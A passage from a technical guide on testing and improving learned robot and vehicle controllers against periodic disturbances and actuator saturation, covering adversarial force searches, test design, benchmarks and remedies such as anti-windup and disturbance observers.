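Engineers can also restrict the adversary to forces that the environment could plausibly produce. Shi and colleagues penalised large network weights to make attacks smoother, and in attacks on the second policy they allowed each value to change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds. A full-strength attack therefore takes at least 0.4 seconds to go from one extreme to the other, and can oscillate at most 1.25 times a second. Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues took such limits from flight data in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025). Their adversary altered six aerodynamic coefficients of a simulated drone, within measured bounds on size and rate of change. Training against this adversary made the drone follow its path more robustly than training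 with random changes.

An adversary whose bandwidth is too narrow to produce harmonics has to replace the square wave at resonance with a sine. This reduces the swing from 12.7 to 10.0 static deflections in the linear example, and from 32 to 18.8 with saturation at a demand ratio of 2. The fairness of the square wave as a test therefore depends on whether the source of the disturbance can produce harmonics, and this matters most where saturation is worst.

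Training on more realistic disturbances doesn't necessarily make a policy more robust than training on cruder ones. Huang (2026), in *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, trained and tested quadrotor policies with five levels of wind realism, from no wind to detailed atmospheric simulations, at speeds up to 12 metres per second. The type of wind used in training made little difference on a hovering racing drone, and training on simple isolated gusts ranked first in every test. Huang concludes that robustness is limited by the available control force, not the realism of the wind. The study didn't include an adversary that searched for the worst wind, so timing may still matter.

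### What a failed attack is worth

An engineer can replay and inspect any failure the attacker finds. If the attacker finds none, the policy may be robust or the search may have been poor. If a policy never falls in 1,000 random trials, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such trials would end in a fall. That bound does not apply to deliberately chosen forces, as the walking robot results showed.

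When Shi and colleagues rewarded the attacker only for lowering the policy's reward, it never made the robot fall. It spoiled the robot's speed control and increased its joint torques, since this reduced the reward more than a fall would. That result alone would have been misleading, because an attacker rewarded for causing falls succeeded against the same kind of policy. For a vehicle in waves, an attacker trained to lower average reward might likewise produce a constant small error and fail to find a rare collision.

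A search for adversarial forcing can be judged by first trying it on a problem with a known answer. On the linear loop with a damping ratio of 0.05, a good search should find forcing that pushes the deflection close to 12.7 times its static value. If it reaches only 10 times, it has found little more than a sine wave, and its failure to break a neural policy is weak evidence that the policy is robust. Repeating the search from several random starting points is also sensible, because Shi and colleagues found that each training run tended to settle on a single attack even when the policy might have had several weaknesses.

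Even a policy that survives a strong attacker may fail against a different one. Shi and colleagues allowed sideways pushes from only one side, retrained the walking policy against the resulting attack, and then trained a new attacker that could push from both sides. The robot fell again, mostly when pushed from the side the first attacker could not use. Vinitsky and colleagues found the same weakness when they swapped opponents, even though the rules of attack stayed the same.

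Repeated rounds of attack and retraining can make a policy more robust. After Shi and colleagues retrained the competition policy with attacks in 5% of its experience, newly trained attackers could not topple it, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. Its average joint torque and speed accuracy barely changed. But even before retraining, the policy had withstood every attack of a single kind and had fallen only to combinations of different kinds. An underwater policy that survives the worst waves could fail when the same waves also disturb its position estimate.

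## How should such a controller be tested?

An engineer deciding where a vehicle may operate needs to know which waves the policy handles well. An adversarial search can find a wave that defeats the policy, but identifying the ones it handles well takes a planned set of tests. These tests must also show whether a good result came from the policy using its limited force well or from test waves that happened to suit its learned behavior.

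### Choosing the test waves

| Property | Values to include | What they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency relative to the plant | A third of the natural frequency, slightly below it, at it, slightly above it | Resonance, and harmonics that cause it |
| Frequency relative to training | Inside the training band, in a gap left within it, slower, faster | Timing that works only for familiar waves |
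| Demand ratio | 0.3, 0.9, 1.15, 1.4 | Needless saturation, and the effect of running out of force |
| Waveform | Sine, square, triangle | Dependence on one shape |
| Phase at the start | Eight, evenly spaced | Failures that depend on when the wave arrives |
| Starting state | At rest on the target, already swinging | A second steady response |
| Pairs of frequencies | Two close together, and two that combine to excite the natural frequency | Failures that single waves don't cause |

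The four demand ratios test the controller with ample force (0.3), with little force to spare (0.9), and below and above the 4/π threshold for sine waves (1.15 and 1.4).

Test frequencies need to be closely spaced near a resonance. The width of a resonance peak is roughly 2ζ times the natural frequency, where ζ is the damping ratio. With ζ = 0.02 and a natural period of 4 seconds, the peak is 0.01 cycles per second wide, so tests spaced 0.05 cycles per second apart could miss it. The free platform has no natural frequency, but the loop it forms with its policy may have one. An engineer can look for this frequency by tapping the platform in still water and timing any oscillation that follows.

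Tests should also compare waveforms with equal fundamentals. A square wave with the same peak as a sine has a 27% larger fundamental, so a worse result could come from its strength rather than its shape. A 2.2-newton square wave has the same fundamental as the 2.8-newton sine used earlier. With a 4-second period, the smallest achievable excursion for the 1-kilogram platform is 0.10 metres under this square wave and 0.13 under the sine, so if a policy does much worse with the square wave, the wave's shape is probably the reason.

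Evenly spaced starting phases are better than random ones for finding failures. On the unstable plant discussed earlier, an 8-second wave at a demand ratio of 1.4 causes failure from about 27% of starting phases. Testing five random phases finds no failures about a fifth of the time. The failing phases form two stretches of about 49 degrees each, so eight phases spaced 45 degrees apart always include at least one from each stretch.

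### Holding out whole bands

Suppose an engineer draws 1,000 training waves at random with periods between 4 and 8 seconds, then draws 100 more for testing. Almost every test wave will closely match one in the training set. The test is harder if the engineer excludes periods between 5 and 6.5 seconds from training and tests on those, because the policy has to handle periods between the ones it was trained on. Waves with periods shorter than 4 seconds or longer than 8 seconds test extrapolation.

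Before training, the engineer has to choose which band of frequencies to leave as a gap in the training range, because a finished policy can only be tested on new frequencies outside that range. The engineer can hold out strengths, waveforms and combinations in the same way, such as waves that are both strong and fast. The held-out waves shouldn't be used to choose between training settings, since that would indirectly fit the policy to them.

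### Lowering the actuator limit

A simple test for whether a policy has force in reserve is to lower the control limit to 80% of its original value and leave the wave unchanged, which raises every demand ratio by a quarter. Suppose a policy holds the platform within 0.05 metres in a 1.8-newton, 4-second wave, but its 2-newton thrusters are always at one limit or the other. Lowering the limit to 1.6 newtons raises the demand ratio from 0.9 to 1.125, and the best achievable excursion is still less than a centimetre. If the policy still stays within 0.05 metres, it had force in reserve that was not apparent from the original log. If its error grows several times larger, it depended on the full force even though staying within 0.05 metres did not require it.

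In stronger waves, the same test distinguishes too little force from bad timing. The table gives the platform's swing, counting only the fundamental component, in the 2.8-newton, 4-second wave when the thrusters always push at full force.

| Timing of the thrust | Swing with 2 N | Swing with 1.6 N | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.10 m | 0.31 m | Three times as large |
| 30 degrees late | 0.57 m | 0.59 m | 3% larger |
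| 60 degrees late | 1.09 m | 1.02 m | 7% smaller |

Lowering the force limit makes a well-timed policy much worse because it was using all its force effectively. A policy that is 30 degrees late hardly changes, so a stronger thruster would help it little. A policy that is 60 degrees late does better with the weaker thruster. Low sensitivity to the limit is therefore reassuring only when the error was already small.

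Lowering the limit by clipping the command at 1.6 newtons leaves smaller commands unchanged, while multiplying the policy's output by 0.8 weakens every command and so also tests a change in gain. If the policy uses its past actions to infer the wave, the first version of the test should give it the clipped action. A second version can give it the unclipped command, to imitate a thruster whose loss of power is not reported to the policy.

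### How long a run has to last

A lightly damped plant approaches its steady swing with a time constant of 1/(ζω), where ω is the angular frequency. With ζ = 0.02 and a 4-second period, this is 1/(0.02 × 1.571), or about 32 seconds. If the controller adds no damping, the swing at resonance reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−t/32) of its final size after t seconds. A 10-second run reaches only 27%, and reaching 95% takes three time constants, about 95 seconds or 24 waves.

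Tests with two waves can need longer runs, because the waves' combined strength rises and falls once every 1/|f₁ − f₂| seconds. Waves with periods of 7 and 8 seconds take 56 seconds to complete one such cycle, and a run should include several cycles.

Run length can even change which controller looks better. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) compared a learned policy with a geometric controller, a conventional design that uses separate feedback loops for a drone's position and orientation. Each had to follow a smoothly moving target from a disturbed start. The learned policy corrected the initial error faster and had the lower average position error, 0.119 metres against 0.158. But it kept a small offset while the geometric controller's error kept shrinking towards zero, so a long enough run favours the geometric controller.

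The scored part of a run should cover a whole number of periods. In *Robust PIDNet Control of a Dual-Actuator Thrust Vectoring Platform*, Calme, Salley and colleagues (2026) tested controllers on a tilting rig whose target traced a circle every 31.4 seconds. They scored the steady error from 20 to 60 seconds, or 1.27 circles, so just over a quarter of the circle counted twice. This may have had little effect on their scores, but the 2.5-second window in the wave studies covered less than one wave.

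A practical rule is to leave the first 20 waves out of the score, measure the error over the next 10, and compare it with the error over waves 11 to 20. If the two errors differ by more than a few percent, the run is too short.

### What to record

A test should first record the raw command and the applied action, along with the value entering the tanh if the policy has one. Calme and colleagues also reported how long the controllers they tested were saturated. A conventional controller with protection against windup was at its limits for 14.5% of the 60-second run, mostly in transients and when the motion reversed, and a second conventional design was saturated for 5.2%. Their own controller never commanded more than 95% of the limit, but its main term is a tanh that flattens out at 90%, so that term can stop responding to errors without the actuator reaching its limit.

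Four other measures add information that an average error or a saturation share leaves out.

**Longest unbroken saturation** is the longest time the actuator stays continuously at one limit. A clipped sine wave with a 4-second period that saturates 49% of the time does so in two stretches of about one second, one at each limit. A single stretch of the same total length would be far more dangerous on an unstable plant. If errors grow exponentially at a rate of 1 per second, an uncorrected error grows 2.7-fold in one second and 7.1-fold in 1.96 seconds.

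**Recovery time** is how long the error takes to return to normal after a strong wave gives way to a weaker one. It should be compared with the shortest time the actuator allows. *Boundary Control of a Modified Timoshenko-Ehrenfest Beam via Reduced-Order Reinforcement Learning* proves a lower bound on the time any controller with limited force needs to remove a given share of a beam's vibration energy. For a single natural frequency, the bound implies that the amplitude can shrink by at most 6.3 static deflections per cycle, where a static deflection is the displacement that constant full force would produce. Calculating the energy removed when full force always opposes the motion gives a tighter limit of 4. Without damping, an amplitude of 10 static deflections therefore takes at least two and a half cycles to remove, so the actuator limit alone does not explain why a policy would need 20.

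**Error over whole periods** should include the largest excursion as well as the average, and failures need a separate count. Glossop and colleagues used a score that divides each episode's return by the number of steps the episode lasted. So a policy that does well for 100 steps and then fails is not penalized for the 150 steps it missed.

**Distance to the failure boundary** is how much stronger the wave can become before the policy fails. The engineer raises the amplitude in small steps until half the runs break the requirement, then divides that amplitude by the largest one expected in service. A result of 1.05 means that a wave 5% stronger than the largest expected would make the policy fail half the time, even if the policy passed every test at the expected strength.

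### Which controllers to compare it with

All the controllers should be tested on the same waves with the same control limit, but the shared limit tests saturation only if they reach it. The beam study gave its learned policy and a conventional controller the same limit of 20, but neither commanded more than 0.94 in the reported results, less than 5% of the limit. In the simplest version of the beam, the policy left 62% less accumulated vibration energy than the conventional controller, but this result doesn't show how either would perform at the limit.

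The main baseline should be a well-tuned conventional controller with anti-windup protection. Kunapuli and colleagues found that earlier drone studies had often given learned policies three advantages: a better-defined objective, training on the actual task, and information about the upcoming path. To remove these advantages, they used an optimiser to tune the conventional controller's eight gains on the same reward and kinds of path as the policy, and gave both controllers the next ten points on the path. The gap was then much smaller than earlier studies had reported, and on a drone carrying a fixed arm, the conventional controller earned slightly more reward.

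For a vehicle in waves, the conventional controller should be tuned on the same waves used to train the policy, not in still water. If the policy receives past actions or a wave forecast, the conventional controller should receive them too.

The simulated actuator also has to be realistic during training. Kunapuli and colleagues trained one policy without motor delays or saturation, then tested it with both. It earned 2.9 out of a possible 15, compared with 13.1 for a policy trained with them. The conventional controller scored about 12.7 when tuned without these effects and 12.6 when tuned with them. Delays and saturation changed together, so we don't know how much each contributed to the first policy's low score.

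Two more runs complete the comparison: the full-knowledge baseline, and one with the actuator off.

### How many runs, and how many policies?

If a controller completes 100 independent runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. Getting the bound below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure.

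The bound applies only if the runs are drawn independently from realistic sea conditions. It doesn't apply to repeated runs of one wave from one starting state, or to a grid of hand-picked waves. Such a grid is good for locating weaknesses, but an engineer who wants a failure rate needs a separate set of runs drawn at random from realistic conditions.

These runs test only one trained policy. Judging the training method requires testing several policies trained from different random seeds. By the same formula, if three out of three are sound, up to 63% of the policies the method produces could still be bad. If ten out of ten are sound, up to 26% could be bad.

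The effect of seeds can depend strongly on the test condition. In *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control*, Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı (2026) trained three policies to guide a conventional walking controller on a simulated four-legged robot. They then tested each policy with sudden changes in the robot's velocity, in six directions and ten sizes from 0.5 to 5 metres per second. Training had included pushes of up to 3 metres per second. Each policy ran 100 episodes in each of the 60 conditions, with the push arriving at different points in the robot's stride.

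All three policies survived every episode with pushes of up to 2 metres per second, so a test confined to that range would have shown no difference in survival. They differed most near the transition from survival to failure. For leftward pushes of 4 metres per second, the standard deviation between their survival rates was 14.7 percentage points. With 100 episodes per policy, chance alone would produce at most about 5 points, so most of the spread probably came from differences between the policies.

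The push at which half the episodes failed was much more consistent, ranging from 3.95 to 4.26 metres per second. Because survival falls steeply near this boundary, a small difference in strength becomes a large difference in pass rate. The boundary therefore summarises a policy better than its pass rate under any one condition.

The boundary in each direction is also a better measure than an average over the grid. The three policies survived 77% of all episodes on average, compared with 50% for a conventional controller under the same actuator limits. But 24 of the 60 conditions were pushes of 2 metres per second or less, which the policies always survived. Without those conditions, their average would be 62%. Banuş and colleagues therefore report this boundary and treat the grid average as a secondary measure.

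The test used single pushes and counted a robot as surviving even if it did not return to its commanded motion. It is unknown whether seeds differ in the same way under waves, but the possibility that they do is a good reason to concentrate runs near the failure boundary.

### What existing benchmarks can vary

| Benchmark | Disturbances it offers | Usefulness for periodic forces |
|---|---|---|
| Suite used by Glossop and colleagues | Noise, steps, impulses, sawtooth and triangle waves, applied to actions, sensors or the plant | Periodic waves built in |
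| *Robust Gymnasium* | Random disturbances to states, actions and rewards | No wave timing to learn from random noise |
| *MSK-Bench* | Action noise, sensor noise, altered plants | Clipping hides some action noise |
| *RobustRLlib* | Altered plants, outside forces, sensor errors, actuator saturation, delays and combinations | Can vary severity over time |

Glossop and colleagues chose disturbance strengths ranging from levels that most policies could handle to levels at which all of them failed.

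*Robust Gymnasium* (2025) suggests Gaussian noise for states or actions, or uniform disturbances between 0.2 and 0.8. The uniform disturbance is always positive, so it is equivalent to a constant push of 0.5 plus noise. Neither can replace testing with a disturbance that reverses direction at regular intervals.

*MSK-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated bodies driven by muscles, adds Gaussian noise to a policy's actions and then clips the result to between −1 and 1. Clipping after adding the noise makes the test easier for a saturated policy, because at a command of 1 the clip removes the positive half of the errors.

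*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the broadest of these. Its settings include external pushes, wind, saturation and delays, which an engineer can combine and vary during an episode. Frequency and phase are not separate settings, so the engineer would have to write a wave as a schedule of changing severity.

Chen and colleagues tested 14 algorithms designed for robustness and six standard ones under 220 conditions, with five seeds per algorithm and 20 episodes per condition. The robust algorithms outperformed the standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest changes, but by only 5.1 under the strongest. The kind of change an algorithm was designed for did not reliably predict where it did best, so a policy described as robust still needs testing on waves.

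In the most relevant results, from a simulated hopping task, delay reduced the tested policies' scores by about two-thirds, and combining several changes reduced them more than any single change did. Wave tests should therefore include runs with extra delay.

### Tests on real hardware

A wave tank can produce chosen frequencies, but the engineer has to measure the force on the vehicle at each one. Higher-frequency waves weaken more quickly with depth, so the same surface height gives different demand ratios at different frequencies. The engineer can measure the force directly by fixing the vehicle to a force sensor, as Wang did at a bridge, and then compare it with the force the thrusters can produce.

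Reflections limit how long a test can run with only the intended waves. The energy of a 2-second wave in deep water travels at about 1.6 metres per second. If the far wall is 20 metres beyond the vehicle, the reflection returns about 26 seconds after the wave first passes. Longer tests need a beach or another absorber at the far wall.

A shaker suits faster vibrations. It moves the base of a structure back and forth, which has the same effect on a mass as a force equal to the mass times the base's acceleration. To reproduce a 2.8-newton force on a 1-kilogram mass, the base must move 1.8 centimetres each way at 2 cycles per second, but 1.13 metres each way at one cycle every 4 seconds, which is farther than most shakers can move.

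Engineers can test drones with fans, but varying the wind speed as a sine wave doesn't produce a sine-wave force, because drag grows with the square of the wind speed. If the speed varies by 50% either side of its average, the force has a constant part and a second harmonic an eighth as large as the fundamental. Engineers should therefore calculate the demand ratio from the measured force.

Moving the target in a sine wave, as in the magnetic levitation experiment, is easier than building any of these rigs, but it doesn't replace a test with an unknown force.

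Long periods of saturation can also damage equipment. Calme and colleagues had several motor drivers fail while tuning the two conventional controllers, and they attribute the failures to sustained saturation. Starting with weak waves and a lower limit set in software reduces this risk, and these runs also count towards the reduced-limit test. The log should include motor current or measured thrust, because an overheated actuator may deliver less thrust than the software limit allows.

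### A test plan for the 1-kilogram platform

Suppose the platform has to stay within 0.2 metres of its target, and its thrusters can deliver 2 newtons in either direction. The engineer first calculates the smallest possible excursion for each test wave. In this example, the waves are sines along one axis, and the calculation applies after any initial drift has stopped.

| Peak force (demand ratio) | 2 s | 4 s | 5.7 s | 8 s | 12 s |
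|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 N (0.3) | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| 1.8 N (0.9) | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| 2.3 N (1.15) | under 0.01 m | 0.01 m | 0.03 m | 0.05 m | 0.11 m |
| 2.8 N (1.4) | 0.03 m | 0.13 m | 0.27 m | 0.54 m | 1.21 m |

No controller can meet the 0.2-metre requirement in three of the conditions in the bottom row. In those, the policy passes if its excursion is at most 1.5 times the smallest possible excursion. In all other conditions, it has to meet the requirement.

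1. **Train with a gap.** Train five policies from different seeds on sines with periods of 4–5 and 6.5–8 seconds and peaks of 0.6–3 newtons. Tune a conventional controller with anti-windup on the same waves.
2. **Run the grid.** Use the 20 conditions in the table with eight phases, two starting states and three waveforms, which makes 960 runs per policy. For the square and triangle waves, match the sine's fundamental and recalculate the smallest possible excursion. Each run lasts 30 waves, and the last ten count.
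3. **Lower the limit.** Repeat the 320 sine runs with the thrust clipped at 1.6 newtons.
4. **Combine waves.** Test periods of 4 and 5 seconds together, then 7 and 8, with combined peaks of 1.8, 2.3 and 2.8 newtons. Continue each run for at least five cycles of rising and falling strength.
5. **Test recovery.** Apply a 2.8-newton wave for 20 cycles, reduce it to 1.8, and measure how long the platform takes to return within 0.2 metres.
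6. **Find the boundary.** At each period, raise the wave's peak in steps of 0.1 newtons until half the runs fail. Then let an adversarial search look for weak spots between the grid points.
7. **Estimate a failure rate.** Choose one policy and run it in 300 new waves drawn at random from the conditions expected in service.

Steps 2 and 3 take about 68 hours of simulated time per policy, or 14 days for all five. The total is about half of what Wang and colleagues used to train a single DOB-Net policy.

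Suppose, for example, that one policy keeps the platform within 0.16 metres in the 2.8-newton, 4-second wave. When the thrust limit falls to 1.6 newtons, its excursion rises to 0.37 metres, close to the 0.33-metre minimum possible at that limit. It times its thrust well in 4-second waves but has almost no force to spare, because even a perfect controller would miss the 0.2-metre requirement once the limit fell below about 1.87 newtons, a loss of only 7%.

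Now suppose the platform swings 0.30 metres each way under the same policy in 2-second waves of the same strength. The smallest possible excursion is 0.03 metres, and the platform would swing only 0.28 metres with its thrusters off. The thrusters are strong enough for this wave, but the policy's timing has not generalised to it. The engineer should retrain the policy with faster waves or reduce its delay before paying for larger thrusters.

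## Which designs and proofs lower the risk?

Retraining is often the easiest remedy for a policy that mistimes its thrust. Engineers can also add conventional components around the policy, hand control to a backup, restrict the policy to a form with a stability proof, or change the hardware. Only a hardware change can give the actuator more force. How well the other remedies work depends largely on what they do once the command reaches the limit.

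### Changing the training

The simplest change is to penalize large actions or abrupt changes in action. This works best when the controller saturates its actuators without needing to, as the flight controller trained in the air did. But smoother actions do not guarantee robustness. Seyde and colleagues found that such penalties helped only slightly against sensor faults.

A penalty on the raw command pulls the policy back towards the limit, but a penalty on the applied action does not, because it is the same for every command beyond the limit. A penalty on changes in the applied action is zero while the actuator stays saturated and applies only when the thrust reverses. The policy can reduce this penalty by reversing gradually, but that may spoil its timing. If it starts each reversal at the right moment and spreads it over half a second, the thrust is about a quarter of a second late, a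 phase lag of about 22 degrees for a 4-second wave and 45 degrees for a 2-second wave.

In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) proposed randomly perturbing the plant's input during training. Control theorists already knew of a simple plant whose optimal controller can fail after a tiny change in the actuator's strength. Venkataraman and Seiler showed that reinforcement learning can produce similarly fragile controllers when the policy measures only part of the plant's state. Stronger perturbations made the controllers more robust but lowered their performance. This training protects against errors in how strongly a command acts on the plant, but, as with white noise, the controller doesn't learn the timing of waves.

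A reward can also target particular frequencies. Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025), in *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, used such a reward to train a controller at LIGO, which detects gravitational waves through tiny movements of mirrors. The controller has to hold the mirrors' tilt steady against ground motion below about 3 cycles per second. But its corrections shake the mirrors at 10–30 cycles per second, and this shaking can hide signals in that range that astronomers want.

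Deep Loop Shaping passes the tilt error and the control command through filters that each keep one band of frequencies. A smooth function converts each filter's output into a score between 0 and 1. The reward is the product of the scores, so a high score in one band can't make up for a low score in another. A policy that scores 0.95 for steadiness and 0.05 for quietness gets a reward of about 0.05, whereas averaging the scores would give it 0.5.

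The team trained the policy in simulation, varying the frequency of the mirrors' unstable motion by up to 20% and the strength of the ground noise up to fivefold. Each episode lasted 1,024 seconds, about a hundred times as long as the underwater vehicles' episodes. In a run of more than ten minutes on the real observatory, control noise at 10–30 cycles per second fell more than 30-fold, from 0.79 to 0.025 counts (LIGO's digital unit). The tilt error rose from 11.3 to 33 counts, or about 80 billionths of a radian, still well within the limit of 250 counts. Because of the reward, the policy produced much less noise but lost some accuracy that the observatory didn't need.

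The tanh output of Buchli and colleagues' policy can't exceed 2,700 counts, 10% below the simulated actuator limit of 3,000. They credit this ceiling for the policy's mild response to a simulated burst near the unstable frequency, whereas an optimized linear controller reacted aggressively. The ceiling prevents hard clipping, but the policy can still saturate in the flat part of the tanh. They also acknowledge that they have no theoretical way to predict their method's robustness. They relied on simulated tests with up to ten times the ground noise, delays of up to 0.2 seconds, and disturbances absent from training.

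When waves overpower the actuator, a reward that penalizes high-frequency thrust can help or hurt, depending on the structure. On the free platform, the best thrust is close to a square wave, so the penalty would discourage it. On a flexible structure whose natural frequency is three times that of the waves, the penalty could keep the square wave's third harmonic from causing resonance.

### Unwinding the controller's memory

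Anti-windup is the standard remedy for errors that build up in a controller's memory during saturation. In the version called back-calculation, the controller measures the gap between its command u and the applied action u_a, and subtracts a multiple of it from the integrator's input:

dI/dt = e − K(u − u_a)

While the actuator is below its limit, the gap is zero and the integrator works normally. During saturation, the integrator stops growing once K times the gap equals the error e.

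In the earlier example, a 1.6-metre swing in 8-second waves changed the integrator's command by about 16 newtons in half a cycle. If the integrator supplies the whole command and K is 0.5 metres per newton, the command can exceed the limit by at most 1.6/0.5 = 3.2 newtons. The controller can then reverse its thrust much sooner when the error changes direction.

Sarhadi extended this method to actuators with limited speed by measuring the gap across the whole actuator. One of his underwater-vehicle controllers had no integrator, so he subtracted the gap from the command itself:

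u = K_p e − K_d dy/dt − K(u − u_a)

Here y is the vehicle's heading, K_p sets how strongly the controller responds to the heading error, and K_d sets how strongly it resists turning. With the study's K = 4, the last term reduces the gap between the command and the rudder's actual position to a fifth of what it would otherwise be. This controller and a protected one with an integrator followed the heading changes about as well as model predictive control, which repeatedly optimizes its next moves subject to the limits. Model predictive control used less effort and tolerated a much longer delay, which could be an important advantage in waves.

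More advanced anti-windup designs use a model of the plant to correct both the command and the measurements that the controller receives. They come with stability proofs, but Sarhadi notes that many require a plant that is stable without control. His vehicle's heading didn't meet this requirement, because without control nothing returns the vehicle to its original heading after a disturbance.

Anti-windup corrects a controller's integrator, which a neural policy may not have. The closest equivalent for such a policy is to feed its memory the applied action instead of the raw command in both training and use, as one would with a disturbance observer. Anti-windup can shorten the recovery after a strong wave, but it can't reduce the error that remains because the actuator is too weak.

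### Estimating the outside force

Some recent walking robots use an observer derived from physics, unlike DOB-Net, whose observer is a learned network. *PACE* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the effects of extra weight, weakened motors and outside pushes into one unknown torque at each joint of a four-legged robot. The observer's estimate moves towards the true torque at a rate equal to the remaining error times the observer's gain, L. The controller subtracts the estimate from each joint's torque command, and the policy also receives the estimate as an input.

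In eleven simulated conditions, PACE's errors in walking speed were 18.1% and 57.0% lower than those of two earlier methods. After an 80-newton sideways push, it recovered in less than half the time either of them took. The real robot carried 11.5 kilograms, nearly its own weight, although the policy had trained with at most 3 kilograms of added mass.

These disturbances were mostly constant loads or brief pushes, which the observer handles better than waves. Han and colleagues prove that the estimation error eventually falls to at most the disturbance's maximum rate of change divided by L, which they set to 1 throughout. If L is 1 per second, the proof allows an error of up to 1.57 times the amplitude of a sine wave with a 4-second period. The actual error is smaller but still 84% of the amplitude, because the estimate is too small and about 57 degrees late. Subtracting the estimate would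 therefore remove only 16% of the wave. It would remove 38% of a wave with an 8-second period and all of a constant load.

*ADAPT* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives a humanoid robot's policy a similar estimate but doesn't subtract it from the torque commands. Each joint's estimate is divided by its motor's maximum torque, which gives the policy a running estimate of the demand ratio. A value of 1 means that the unexplained load equals the maximum torque. When the robot carried uneven hand loads absent from training, it changed its posture to compensate. This response can still work when a motor has no torque left, because it changes the load on the joint.

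The observer calculates motor torque from an ideal motor model, so it treats any shortfall in a real motor's torque as an outside load. If the controller responds by commanding more torque, the motor will deliver it only if it is below its limit.

Giving the disturbance estimate to the policy may be better than just subtracting it. If an observer on the 1-kilogram platform estimates the 2.8-newton, 4-second wave perfectly, subtracting the estimate produces the clipped sine from the earlier table and a swing of 0.20 metres. A policy that receives the same estimate can learn to use the square wave, which halves the swing.

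Subtracting the estimate can also block the policy's corrections. At the wave's crest, the compensator already commands more thrust than the thrusters can produce, so small corrections have no effect, just as the corrections for the ripple had none in the earlier two-wave example.

### Learning only what the observer misses

In residual control, a conventional controller produces most of the command and a learned policy adds a correction. *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a six-joint robot arm. The conventional part is a predictive controller with a disturbance observer, whose filter removes sensor noise above about 1.8 cycles per second. The filter also weakens and delays the estimate of fast disturbances. By itself, the filter leaves about 12% of a disturbance uncancelled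 at 0.25 cycles per second, 44% at 1 and 84% at 5.

The policy learns to cancel this remainder. Kim and colleagues train it with a curriculum that sets the disturbance frequencies relative to the filter's cutoff. This is sensible because it concentrates learning where the conventional observer is weak. In tests on the real arm, tracking error fell by 27.8%, and by 38.0% under vibration of the arm's base, which had not occurred in training.

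A calculated bound that changes with the arm's state limits the policy's correction. The bound comes from an analysis of input-to-state stability, which means that a system's error stays within a limit that depends on the size of the disturbance. Clipping the correction to this bound keeps the tracking error inside a certified envelope whatever the policy outputs. This is strong protection against a bad network, but it assumes the motors deliver the combined command.

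That assumption can fail. The predictive controller can exceed its torque limits for a penalty, because they are soft constraints. The system then subtracts the observer's estimate from the controller's torque and adds the policy's correction. If a motor can supply 10 newton-metres and the predictive controller commands 9, adjustments totalling 3 in the same direction would exceed the limit. The controller would have to reserve torque for these adjustments, or the proof would have to account for clipping at the motor's limit.

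L1 adaptive control adds a compensator to a trained policy. A model predicts the plant's next state, and a fast estimator estimates the unknown force that would account for any difference between the prediction and the measurement. A low-pass filter removes the fast part of this estimate, and the controller subtracts the rest from its command. Even with a perfect estimator, a simple filter with a cutoff of 10 radians per second would leave 16% of a 4-second wave and 30% of a 2-second wave uncancelled.

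The fast estimator in L1 control makes it attractive for a policy that is hard to retrain. But Han and colleagues warn that adding adaptation after training changes the plant that the policy effectively controls, so they keep their observer active throughout training. The usual guarantees for L1 control also assume that the actuator delivers the filtered command. At a demand ratio of 1.4, a faster estimator only makes the command reach the limit sooner.

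### Handing control to a backup

A supervisor can switch to another controller when the policy performs poorly. *Improved Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control of Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a simulated particle accelerator. The policy had been trained to set 22 magnets that keep the beam narrow over a 12-metre section. If the beam became too wide, the supervisor switched to a method called bounded extremum seeking.

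This method needs no model of the accelerator. It changes each magnet setting Q at the rate

dQ/dt = √(αω) cos(ωt − kV)

where V is the measured reward, and α, ω and k are numbers that the engineer chooses, with a different ω for each magnet. The cosine makes the setting move back and forth. When a movement raises V, the cosine's phase advances more slowly, so the setting goes on moving in the helpful direction for longer. On average, each setting drifts towards higher reward at kα/2 times the slope of V. The rate of change never exceeds √(αω), however noisy the measurement is.

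In the test, two magnets followed sine waves that repeated every 100 steps. Their amplitude rose from 0.25 to 0.75, while one of the two also shifted along the beamline by up to 150 millimetres. The policy could not control these magnets and had to compensate with the other 20. Its reward stayed at about 0.8 out of a possible 1 until around step 160, and then its performance fell. With the backup available, the reward stayed well above 0.6 when the disturbance was greatest. The combined controller also did better overall than either method alone.

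The magnet's shift, rather than the sine waves, may have been the main cause of the policy's failure. Performance fell when the magnet had shifted by about 100 millimetres and the sine amplitude was still near its starting value, and it recovered as the magnet moved back. If the amplitude kept growing as the paper's schedule describes, the sine waves were stronger during the recovery than when performance fell. Confirming the cause would require testing each disturbance separately.

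Saxena and colleagues found a similar benefit with a simulated robot arm that had to push a block towards a moving goal. The policy had been trained with fixed goals, and when the goal moved in a circle, the arm lost effective contact with the block. Switching to extremum seeking once the arm touched the block let it keep pushing and reach the goal.

A backup must work within the same actuator limits as the policy. Extremum seeking bounds how fast a setting changes but not how far, so many small changes can still bring a magnet to its limit. It also takes time to find the right direction, which may be acceptable for a slowly drifting accelerator but not for a falling pole.

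The supervisor also has to switch early enough. On the unstable plant used earlier, with a control limit of 2, switching at x = 1.4 guarantees recovery only from disturbances weaker than 0.6, which is a demand ratio of 0.3.

### Proofs that include the actuator limit

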